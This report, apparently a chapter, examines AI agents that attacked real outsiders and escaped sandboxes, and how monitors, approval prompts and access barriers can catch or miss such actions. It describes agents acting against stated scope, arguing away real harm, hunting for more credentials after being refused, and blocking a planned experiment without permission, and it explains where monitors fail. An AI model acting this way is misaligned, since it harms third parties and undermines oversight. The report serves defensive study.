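On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, a step called compaction, and any warning the summary omits is lost. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what happens when the warning survives. During a July test at AISI, Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. The researchers made up to 16 edits to the agent's summary, each suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. The agent continued its attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16 edits.

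The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. They point out that scope rules appear more often in a prompt than in a summary. The rest of this summary also still described an attack in progress. An agent might reasonably find that confusing, but being unsure whether an attack is allowed is a reason to stop and ask.

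### What agents say and what they do

After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often as before. Järviniemi and colleagues found this kind of gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI. The result depends partly on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Claude models.

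The internal research model that broke into an unrelated company behaved similarly. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said it would not in 225 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

A developer who tests an agent by asking it questions could therefore judge it much too favourably. The AISI researchers suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend, may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this because they had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training.

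They also examined the model's arguments when it called the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An agent that was merely bad at weighing evidence should sometimes err the other way. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

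### Making it acceptable to fail

The internal research model looked for other targets after its assigned machine had shut down. Anthropic replayed this with an added instruction telling the model that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the task without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task every time, within four turns of discovering that the machine was gone. When the replay started from a later point, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

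This small change to the interface worked better than most of the warnings, but it helps in fewer cases, because the agent has to recognise that the task has become impossible. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after failing to find the flag on its assigned target, which was still running.

Training can also teach agents to stop. Anthropic has built practice tasks that contain a legitimate obstacle and cannot be completed, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its results on alignment tests were only slightly worse.

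The company removed those tasks because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from partway through training and trained it further with a larger set of alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same point, averaged 4.1. The penalty for unnecessary questions is also somewhat suspect, because it may teach a model to ask fewer questions of every kind, including the one about which Calder to pay.

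### How newer models compare

Anthropic tested whether later models behave better by giving them the incident transcripts and letting each one take the next turn. In replays from the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, Opus 4.7 declined to proceed about 17% of the time, Opus 5 just under half the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82% of the time. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful package, Mythos 5 declined 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Opus 5 every time.

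The third transcript, in which the internal research model was about to attack neighbouring machines, doesn't fit the pattern. Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. These are also odd tests of a model's character, because each newer model had to continue from another model's earlier actions and had only one turn to object.

Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that each model played from the beginning. In one, the agent could capture the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In another exercise, agents had coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking their sandbox's boundary.

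| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures show one very bad model and no steady improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look much safer than Mythos 5, which acted harmfully in 82% of 150 runs, but so does the older Opus 4.7, which acted harmfully in 22%. The sandbox figures, however, mostly fall from older models to newer ones.

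Anthropic warns against relying much on the exact rates or the ranking of the models, because the software that ran the exercise actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits, either. A bigger problem is that the exercise was a simulation, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Reaching that conclusion on poor evidence is still a fault, even though it was correct. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

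In a separate comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated security challenges to measure how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Mythos 5.1's 33% in the other exercise and 0.3% in this one come from different set-ups and definitions of harm, which is a good reason not to quote either as the model's rate of misconduct.

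A low attack rate can also have causes other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical barriers, such as trouble getting an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly gave the better reason that the attack was harmful or out of scope. However, they also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra is also difficult to judge, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated.

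### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every wrong target, so training is useful only if it changes behaviour in situations the model has not practised. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it can. This Anthropic study used older Claude models and three fictional dilemmas in which an agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

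Training a model on thousands of test-like dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Another training set used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake, gives careful advice. Although these conversations look unlike the test, a small set of them worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

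Training on other material unlike the test also helped. When the researchers trained models on stories about AIs acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. A company that did only this would still have most of the problem but could no longer use the test to detect it.

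*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) helps to explain why the results vary so much. Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical alignment training but first had them read different documents about their intended values. The models ended up with different values, so the training examples alone did not determine what they learned.

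The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, but they did not claim that most of it does. They also say their methods cannot replace sound rewards in the rest of training. Anthropic has used these methods in its production models since Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.7 had presumably received this training before it attacked a real company.

The type of error also matters here. In the fictional dilemmas the wrongdoing is obvious, and an agent that blackmails an engineer knows whom it is threatening. That is a violation, and better values are a sensible remedy. An agent that clears the production database because a settings file labels it "test" has made a mistake, which even an agent with excellent values could make. Nobody appears to have measured whether training on ethical dilemmas makes an agent check a database address more carefully. The practice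 tasks that reward accepting failure are more relevant, since they reduced biased reasoning about real and simulated targets.

### Cases that nobody listed

Training can still help an agent stop in cases that nobody built a barrier for. A type, a credential or a network rule enforces a distinction that somebody drew in advance, and nobody had drawn one that covered the murder tip that Haiku 4.5 invented. An agent that considered who would read the tip and what they would do about it could have stopped without a rule about police forms.

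Some agents do reason like this. In one of AISI's simulated challenges, Opus 5 considered hijacking an outside code repository and rejected the idea as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Judgment also matters after a barrier blocks an action, because it determines whether the agent reports the block or looks for a credential with more access.

But judgment varies, even when the same model faces the same situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company founder who asks an agent to send investors a misleading notice about their final payout. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice and later removed a suspicious payment from the accounts when asked. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors although the founder had told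 it to stop acting. These cases show that such behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs, because the researchers were searching for failures.

AISI (2026) concludes from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Ordinary work is harder to protect this way, because an agent that deals with the public will keep meeting targets that nobody thought to list. The agent's owner then has to rely partly on its judgment, including about when to override the owner. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, agents objected to a planned experiment on an AI model. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and told the team each time.

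## Monitoring and approving actions

An owner who does not want to depend on the agent's judgment can have a person or a monitor check its actions. A monitor is a separate model or program that reads the actions and flags or blocks some of them. The effectiveness of either check depends largely on when it happens.

Suppose an agent is about to empty the production database instead of the test copy. A blocking monitor or a person who has to approve the delete call can prevent this by refusing the call before it runs. Someone who reviews the transcript the next morning can only limit the consequences, for example by restoring a backup and cancelling the credential. Even very fast detection can come too late, as it did for GitLab's engineer.

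A blocking monitor and a human approver are not forcing functions, because the agent can still issue the wrong call and either may let it through.

### How auto mode checks a call

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a blocking monitor called auto mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions skip the check, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. A language model classifier checks most others, including shell commands, against the user's messages and more than 20 rules. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When the classifier refuses a call, the agent is given the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

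Anthropic tuned the classifier partly to catch what it calls honest mistakes, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test one. In one of its examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

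### Replaying the 2026 incidents

Anthropic later ran this classifier on the transcripts of the three incidents it had reported in July. It also tried an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event and is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
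| Mythos 5 publishes a harmful package | 66% | Flagged about 1%, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Internal research model attacks an unrelated company | 7% | Flagged the incident only because the model wrote about the harm |

The auto mode figures come from transcripts in which nothing had blocked the agent, and a real block would have changed what came next. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company after a block, while Mythos 5 often kept trying. Anthropic expects the classifier would eventually have stopped Mythos 5, but did not run enough tests to know how often an action would have got past the classifier.

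Anthropic suggests the figure was only 7% because the third run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode had instructions to allow normal activity in such exercises. The classifier therefore had good grounds to allow hacking and little evidence that the machine belonged to a stranger.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But many of those turns came before the model reached the internet, while it was still attacking its intended target. The classifiers detect hacking regardless of the target, so they would have ended the legitimate exercise too. They also would not stop a payment to the wrong Calder, because it involves no hacking.

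In August, Anthropic described a new classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it gives no detection rate, and it built the monitors with those incidents in mind.

### Why a monitor can share the agent's mistake

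The offline monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions because it read the model's reasoning, which included the claim that the internet was simulated. If that were true, publishing a harmful package would hurt nobody. A monitor often has little information about a target beyond its address and what the agent has written about it. When the agent is wrong about the target, the monitor starts from the same false premise and may miss a harmful action, even if its own reasoning is sound and the agent is not trying to deceive anyone.

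Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from auto mode's classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it with claims such as "this target is definitely agent-owned". It also removes tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Without them, however, the classifier cannot determine where a target came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it.

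In the third incident, the offline monitor would have missed the attack without the model's reasoning. It flagged nothing in the instructions, tool calls or results, but the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and have a person review anything either one flags.

### Rules missing from the request

A monitor that ignores the agent's reasoning can still go wrong if it works from the same incomplete request as the agent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, which each have an automatic permission checker. The agents carried out 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The benchmark's answer key listed the targets the agent was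 allowed to change in each task, so this test measures wrong-target actions more directly than most.

In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved. According to the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user had not said so in the request.

| Checker | Approved actions on forbidden targets | Blocked actions on permitted targets |
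|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code's result is surprising because Anthropic lists acting on a similarly named job as something auto mode should block.

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule the agent broke was not in the request or in anything its tools had returned, so the checkers could only have guessed. Stronger models were no better at telling forbidden actions from allowed ones. Showing the checker who owned each file didn't help overall either, since ownership matters only if there is a rule about it.

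Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request, such as that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named project. When the checkers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. Information about the target became useful once the scope was stated. In a separate comparison of nine models, the miss rate was 9% with the scope alone and 1% with tool results and the target's current details added.

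These figures are close to best-case because the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key. In ordinary work, somebody has to know the rule and think to write it down. When the agents received the statements and did the tasks again, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so giving the statements to the agent may matter more than giving them to the checker. Once someone has written "only files belonging to this user", a server can often enforce the rule without a language model interpreting it.

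### One deletion or 154 actions

Even a weak monitor may stop a long intrusion, because it has many chances. Suppose it catches each harmful action with probability p, and missing one action does not make it more likely to miss the next. The chance that n actions all escape is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7's attack on the real company lasted 154 actions, from about action 1,816 to action 1,969. It began downloading email addresses after the first 25 actions. The table gives the chance that a monitor catches nothing during all 154 actions, during the first 25, and during a single deletion.

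| Chance of catching each action | One deletion | 25 actions | 154 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| 7% | 93% | 16% | 0.001% |
| 55% | 45% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

On this assumption, a monitor that catches only 7% of actions would almost certainly block something during the attack, probably before the first download. But the block has to end the run or bring in a person, because stopping only 7% of the actions would not protect the company.

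The same monitor would fail to catch a single irreversible deletion 93% of the time. Auto mode caught 83% of the actions in Anthropic's set of 52, and at that rate about one wrong deletion in six would still go through. The reported Prisma reset took one command, so a monitor would have had one chance to stop it.

The reassuring numbers for long attacks depend on the misses being independent, and a shared false belief breaks that assumption. Imagine that in 45% of intrusions the monitor accepts the agent's account of its target and blocks nothing, while in the other 55% it rejects the account and blocks everything. It still blocks 55% of all actions, but 45% of the intrusions succeed, whether they last ten actions or ten thousand. If q is the probability that the monitor shares the false belief for the whole run, the chance that every action escapes is

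q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ.

A longer attack shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below q. A second monitor with the same model and information may hardly reduce q. Real cases fall between the two extremes. Auto mode would have blocked some of Opus 4.7's actions and allowed others within a single run, so no single belief determined every decision. But in the third incident, the instruction to allow normal exercise activity applied to every action the agent took.

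The formula also treats one flag as enough, which is reasonable for a monitor that blocks actions but less reasonable for one that only reports them. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions to publish its package, so flagging 1% of them would produce about 14 flags. Anthropic still concludes that its offline monitor would probably have missed the incident, but doesn't explain how many flags would have been enough. A handful is easy to overlook. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless run of the same length would produce five or six flags.

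### Asking the user

The user has a big advantage over any monitor because they know what they meant by the request. In the case of the experiment files, the user could have seen at once that the files were someone else's. But the user can catch such a mistake only if the approval prompt shows the target and they read it.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

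Testers refused the dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using these results to promote auto mode, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own code. The commands were also obviously dangerous. A command aimed at the wrong system usually differs from the right one only in a name or an address, so both testers and auto mode might catch fewer of those.

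The published counts also show that combining the two checks would gain little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of these, or about 5%. They should have refused about 16 if the two kinds of error had been independent, so they did worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Only 31.8% said they check which file a request names, although most said they look more closely at requests to write or delete. People tend to overestimate how careful they are, so respondents may review requests less carefully than they reported.

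Something similar happens when people review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer inline comments. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient overall.

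Even an attentive user may lack the information they need, because the prompt may not contain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show which files the script will change.

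Clearer and fewer prompts probably help, but don't solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who approved each action from a plain-language description blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions, far better than Anthropic's testers did. Still, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, though the task didn't call for deleting it.

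Another group first set rules for categories such as spending and deleting, and blocked about 20 percentage points less. For 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", although "never" was available, so those decisions went back to a prompt. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing rules in advance protects people only when the rules block actions without a prompt.

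It may be better for agents to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending more actions to a reviewer who gets tired can make the system less safe, though it used a model and did not test this on people. Claude Code's users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections will have nothing to do with safety, but a plan that names the database at the top gives the user a better chance to notice the wrong one than a prompt that follows dozens of others.

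Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with the company's own experiment, unless these reviews are rare and careful enough to differ from routinely clicking "approve".

### How long detection took

Reviews after the event have often come months late.

| Event | When it happened | When somebody acted on it |
|---|---|---|
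| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | During a test run | PyPI removed it after about an hour |
| Earliest of the incidents reported in July | April 2026 | Anthropic found them on 24 July |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks a third party | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August |
| Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October |

PyPI's automated security system was by far the quickest, but even it acted only after strangers' systems had installed the package.

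The April runs went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' sandbox escape, and found three incidents the next day. The transcripts already contained the evidence, but until then Anthropic had generally run automatic checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The first search missed the January incident, which took about seven months to find.

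For the police tip, the gap was 81 days, from the date Fortune reports to the date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. An invented witness account is easy to withdraw the same afternoon, but over eleven weeks detectives could have spent time on it or questioned someone. A spam filter happened to prevent that.

Faster review would have helped most where harm was still growing. Someone watching Opus 4.7's run could have stopped it after the email addresses and before the deleted account, about 50 actions later. Finding the first run in April could also have prevented later attacks on the company by other runs of the same exercise.

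### Catching what no rule mentions

A monitor, like the agent's own judgment, can stop an action on a target that nobody thought to list. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In another case, Claude was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand containers and delete jobs training models on hundreds of processors.

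Monitors work better when they check facts about the target themselves instead of relying on what the agent believes. Before a code upload runs, auto mode now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a serious leak depending on where the code goes. It also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Anthropic added these checks after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

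Engineers can also use monitoring to find missing barriers. Anthropic found the misconfigured sandboxes in its internal evaluations by running automated monitors over the transcripts, and it found the open internet connection in Irregular's exercises during its July review. Engineers could then close these gaps, and a closed network connection blocks the next attempt even if no monitor notices it.

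## Does the medical example carry over to software agents?

Hospitals turned to incompatible connectors because labels and retraining had not stopped people from joining the wrong lines. The argument for treating agents the same way has five premises:

1. Operators keep making wrong-target errors despite training and vigilance.
2. Designers can list the wrong pairings in advance.
3. Every action passes through the interface that the designers have constrained.
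4. The operator cannot remake that interface.
5. The barrier costs an acceptable amount of usefulness.

Therefore designers should build forcing functions first, and leave to training and monitoring whatever the barriers don't cover.

The argument mostly holds even if some of these premises are partly false. If designers can list only half of the wrong pairings, they still get a barrier against that half. But if the agent can bypass or rebuild the interface, the barrier may prevent very little.

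### Errors persist under training

Hospitals retrained their staff for decades and the errors continued, which is strong evidence that training alone does not prevent them. Agents have a much shorter record, and it changes faster. A nurse who qualifies this year will make errors for the same reasons as one who qualified in 1996, but developers replace their models every few months, and in some simulated tests the newer models attack outsiders far less often. A developer can also fix a fault once and send the fix to every copy of the model. So a sceptic could accept that agents make errors today and still doubt that they will in three years.

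But a lower error rate may not mean fewer errors if agents also do more. Suppose better training cuts wrong deletions from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, while a company's agents go from 50,000 deletions a year to 500,000. The company still loses data five times a year. Training also has to reduce honest mistakes, and most of the measured progress is on attacks that the agent had some reason to think were wrong.

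The premise therefore holds for present agents, but it is uncertain whether it will hold for future ones. That may be enough, because a company can lift a software restriction in an afternoon if its agents stop needing it, far more easily than a hospital can go back after replacing all its needles and syringes.

### Designers can list the wrong pairings

The connector standard covers six uses, which makes 15 pairs to keep apart. A company with 1,000 databases has 499,500 pairs, and each new copy of a database adds more. The medical example would be useless to designers if they had to go through the wrong pairings one by one.

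Software can refuse access to every target by default and permit only the few a job needs. Security engineers have recommended this since the 1960s under the name "fail-safe defaults", partly because people soon notice a missing permission but may not notice a missing prohibition until an accident happens.

Software can also make finer distinctions than physical connectors can. A spinal connector differs from a connector for veins, but it fits any patient's spinal needle. A credential can grant access to only one database out of a thousand, and specifying the thousandth database takes no more work than specifying the first.

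Checking for conflicts is quicker too, because a program can do it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include a program in AgentCap that examines a policy before any agent runs under it. The program looks for permissions that an agent should not hold together, such as access to private data and a way to send it out. It classified all 28 pairs of the eight permissions in their customer-service policy, and 55 pairs for banking. Choosing a wrong target is a different problem, but a similar program could list every database that an agent's permissions reach. It could not tell whether the person who wrote the policy had trusted the wrong source.

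The hard part is knowing the right targets before the job starts. That is easy for an agent that always works on one code repository, and close to impossible for one that books travel or answers email. Owners who get tired of adding entries to the list will tend to permit whole categories. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity from NIST, the US standards agency, says that broad permissions attached to a job role remain a problem, although specialists have long tried to narrow them. A list drawn up beforehand also doesn't help when both targets belong on it, as both Calders do.

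### Every action passes through the interface

Computer scientists call this requirement complete mediation. The principle dates from 1975 and holds that a system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires caution about relying on remembered permissions. If an owner withdraws an agent's access at noon, the system must not grant an afternoon request based on a check it made that morning.

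Hospital connectors physically enforce something close to complete mediation. A drug from a syringe can reach the patient only through whatever joins the syringe to the line, however rushed the staff are. The main exceptions are joints further up the line, such as the one between a bag and its tubing.

An agent with a delete tool, a shell and a browser may have three ways to reach the same database, and a rule inside the delete tool covers only one of them. Das therefore counts a component as the final check only if nothing can take effect without it. Under the draft, any other route to the same effect, such as a direct web request, a browser or a shell command, must either apply the check or be unable to produce the effect.

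Delegation can also let agents bypass tool restrictions. In one of Das's examples, an agent allowed only to search passes work to a second agent, which runs a shell command. Each agent uses only its permitted tools, but together they do something nobody meant to allow.

AgentCap's guarantee depends on nobody being able to bypass its tool interface. That assumption is reasonable in a benchmark, where the researchers supply all the tools, but much less reasonable on a developer's laptop, where, as NIST notes, people commonly run agents under their own user accounts with all of those accounts' permissions.

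It is usually better to put the check on the receiving system. The production server handles every deletion, whichever tool or script sent it, so one rule there can replace many rules on the agent's side. The hospital equivalent is changing the fitting on the patient's line, which every syringe has to use.

This arrangement tends to fail during maintenance. GitLab's engineer deleted the wrong data during a repair that required access to both machines, and a server has to accept commands from someone while it is being fixed. An agent that does repairs could get a credential for one machine that expires when the repair ends, though the agent could still damage that machine.

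Software has one large advantage here because a company can test the barrier as often as it likes. Every night, a program on the agent's machine could try to alter a dummy record in production by each known route and alert someone if an attempt succeeds. The Japanese gas outlet lost its pin guide at some point in eight months without anyone noticing. A nightly test would find the equivalent fault by morning, provided the test covered the route the fault opened.

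### The operator cannot remake the interface

A nurse needs a suitable part to make an adapter, and rarely makes one. In one American trial, staff replaced the safety connector twice in 202 uses, both times under pressure. An agent can write its own adapter in seconds, using a few lines of code that send the request another way, so it can remake the interface on its own side of the connection far more easily than a nurse can.

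The receiving end can be harder to alter in software than in the medical example. The nurse holds both halves of the connection, whereas the production server can run on a machine that the agent cannot edit and check signatures with keys that the agent never sees. Designers should assume that the agent can alter any check that depends on something it can write to, including local settings and the scripts that wrap its tools.

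How much a gap matters depends on what the agent does after a refusal. An agent that picked the wrong target through a slip or a mistake may need only the refusal to correct itself. Another agent may treat the refusal as an obstacle to finishing the task and keep trying.

Suppose there are 100 ways to reach production and an engineer has closed 99 of them. If an agent takes one of the 100 by mistake, and each is equally likely, it reaches production 1% of the time. But an agent that tries one way after another will eventually find the one still open. A barrier's good record against slips is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an agent that searches for a way through.

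The same agent can make a mistake and then, when refused, look for a credential with more access. US government guidance now plans for this. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential to gain more. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, goes further and advises organisations to design their controls expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

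These practices are voluntary and mainly concern highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions. Most of the benchmarks for agent barriers test defenses against such instructions, so good scores are weak evidence that a barrier prevents control incidents.

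The agencies also recommend that people and AI systems test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. They recommend using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems.

A barrier that stops only slips is still useful, partly because it makes any action that later gets past it easier to interpret. Security engineers have long distinguished features that prevent mistakes from features that protect against a determined user, and they have pointed out that anyone who gets past the first kind probably meant to. If the production system rejects a deletion from the test account and then receives the same deletion under an administrator's key, the owner can rule out a mistyped address and start looking for a violation.

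### The loss of usefulness is acceptable

AgentCap lowered its agents' success rate on ordinary tasks by two to seven percentage points. Progent, using rules that a model wrote for each task, lowered success by about 13 points in the one available comparison. With CaMeL, agents completed none of the tasks that required a change of plan. The premise is plausible for predictable work under a policy written by someone who knows that work, but it is often false for open-ended jobs.

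Whether a given loss is acceptable depends on what the barrier prevents. Let *l* be the share of tasks that fail because of the barrier and *v* the value of a task. Let *p* be the share of tasks in which the barrier stops a wrong-target action, and *H* the harm that such an action would do. The barrier is worth having when

pH > lv.

If the barrier makes 3% of tasks fail, each task is worth £20, and the barrier stops one wrong deletion in 10,000 tasks, it pays for itself once a wrong deletion costs more than £6,000. Losing a production database could easily cost that much, but sending a meeting invitation to the wrong colleague would not. A company could therefore restrict deletions and payments tightly and leave calendar access unrestricted.

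The sum probably overstates the harm the barrier does, because a person can often finish a job that it stopped. Delay is also less dangerous than in a hospital, where a missing part can hold up an urgent dose. The exception is an emergency repair at night, which is also when a tired engineer is most likely to give the agent an administrator's key.

Even if all five premises hold, they don't show that barriers should come first, because the same week of work might prevent more harm if engineers spent it on something else. GitLab made roughly this judgment when it put recovery ahead of blocking commands. The argument for building the barrier first is strongest for actions that a backup can't undo, such as sending an email or publishing a harmful package that strangers install.

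### Who has to make the other half

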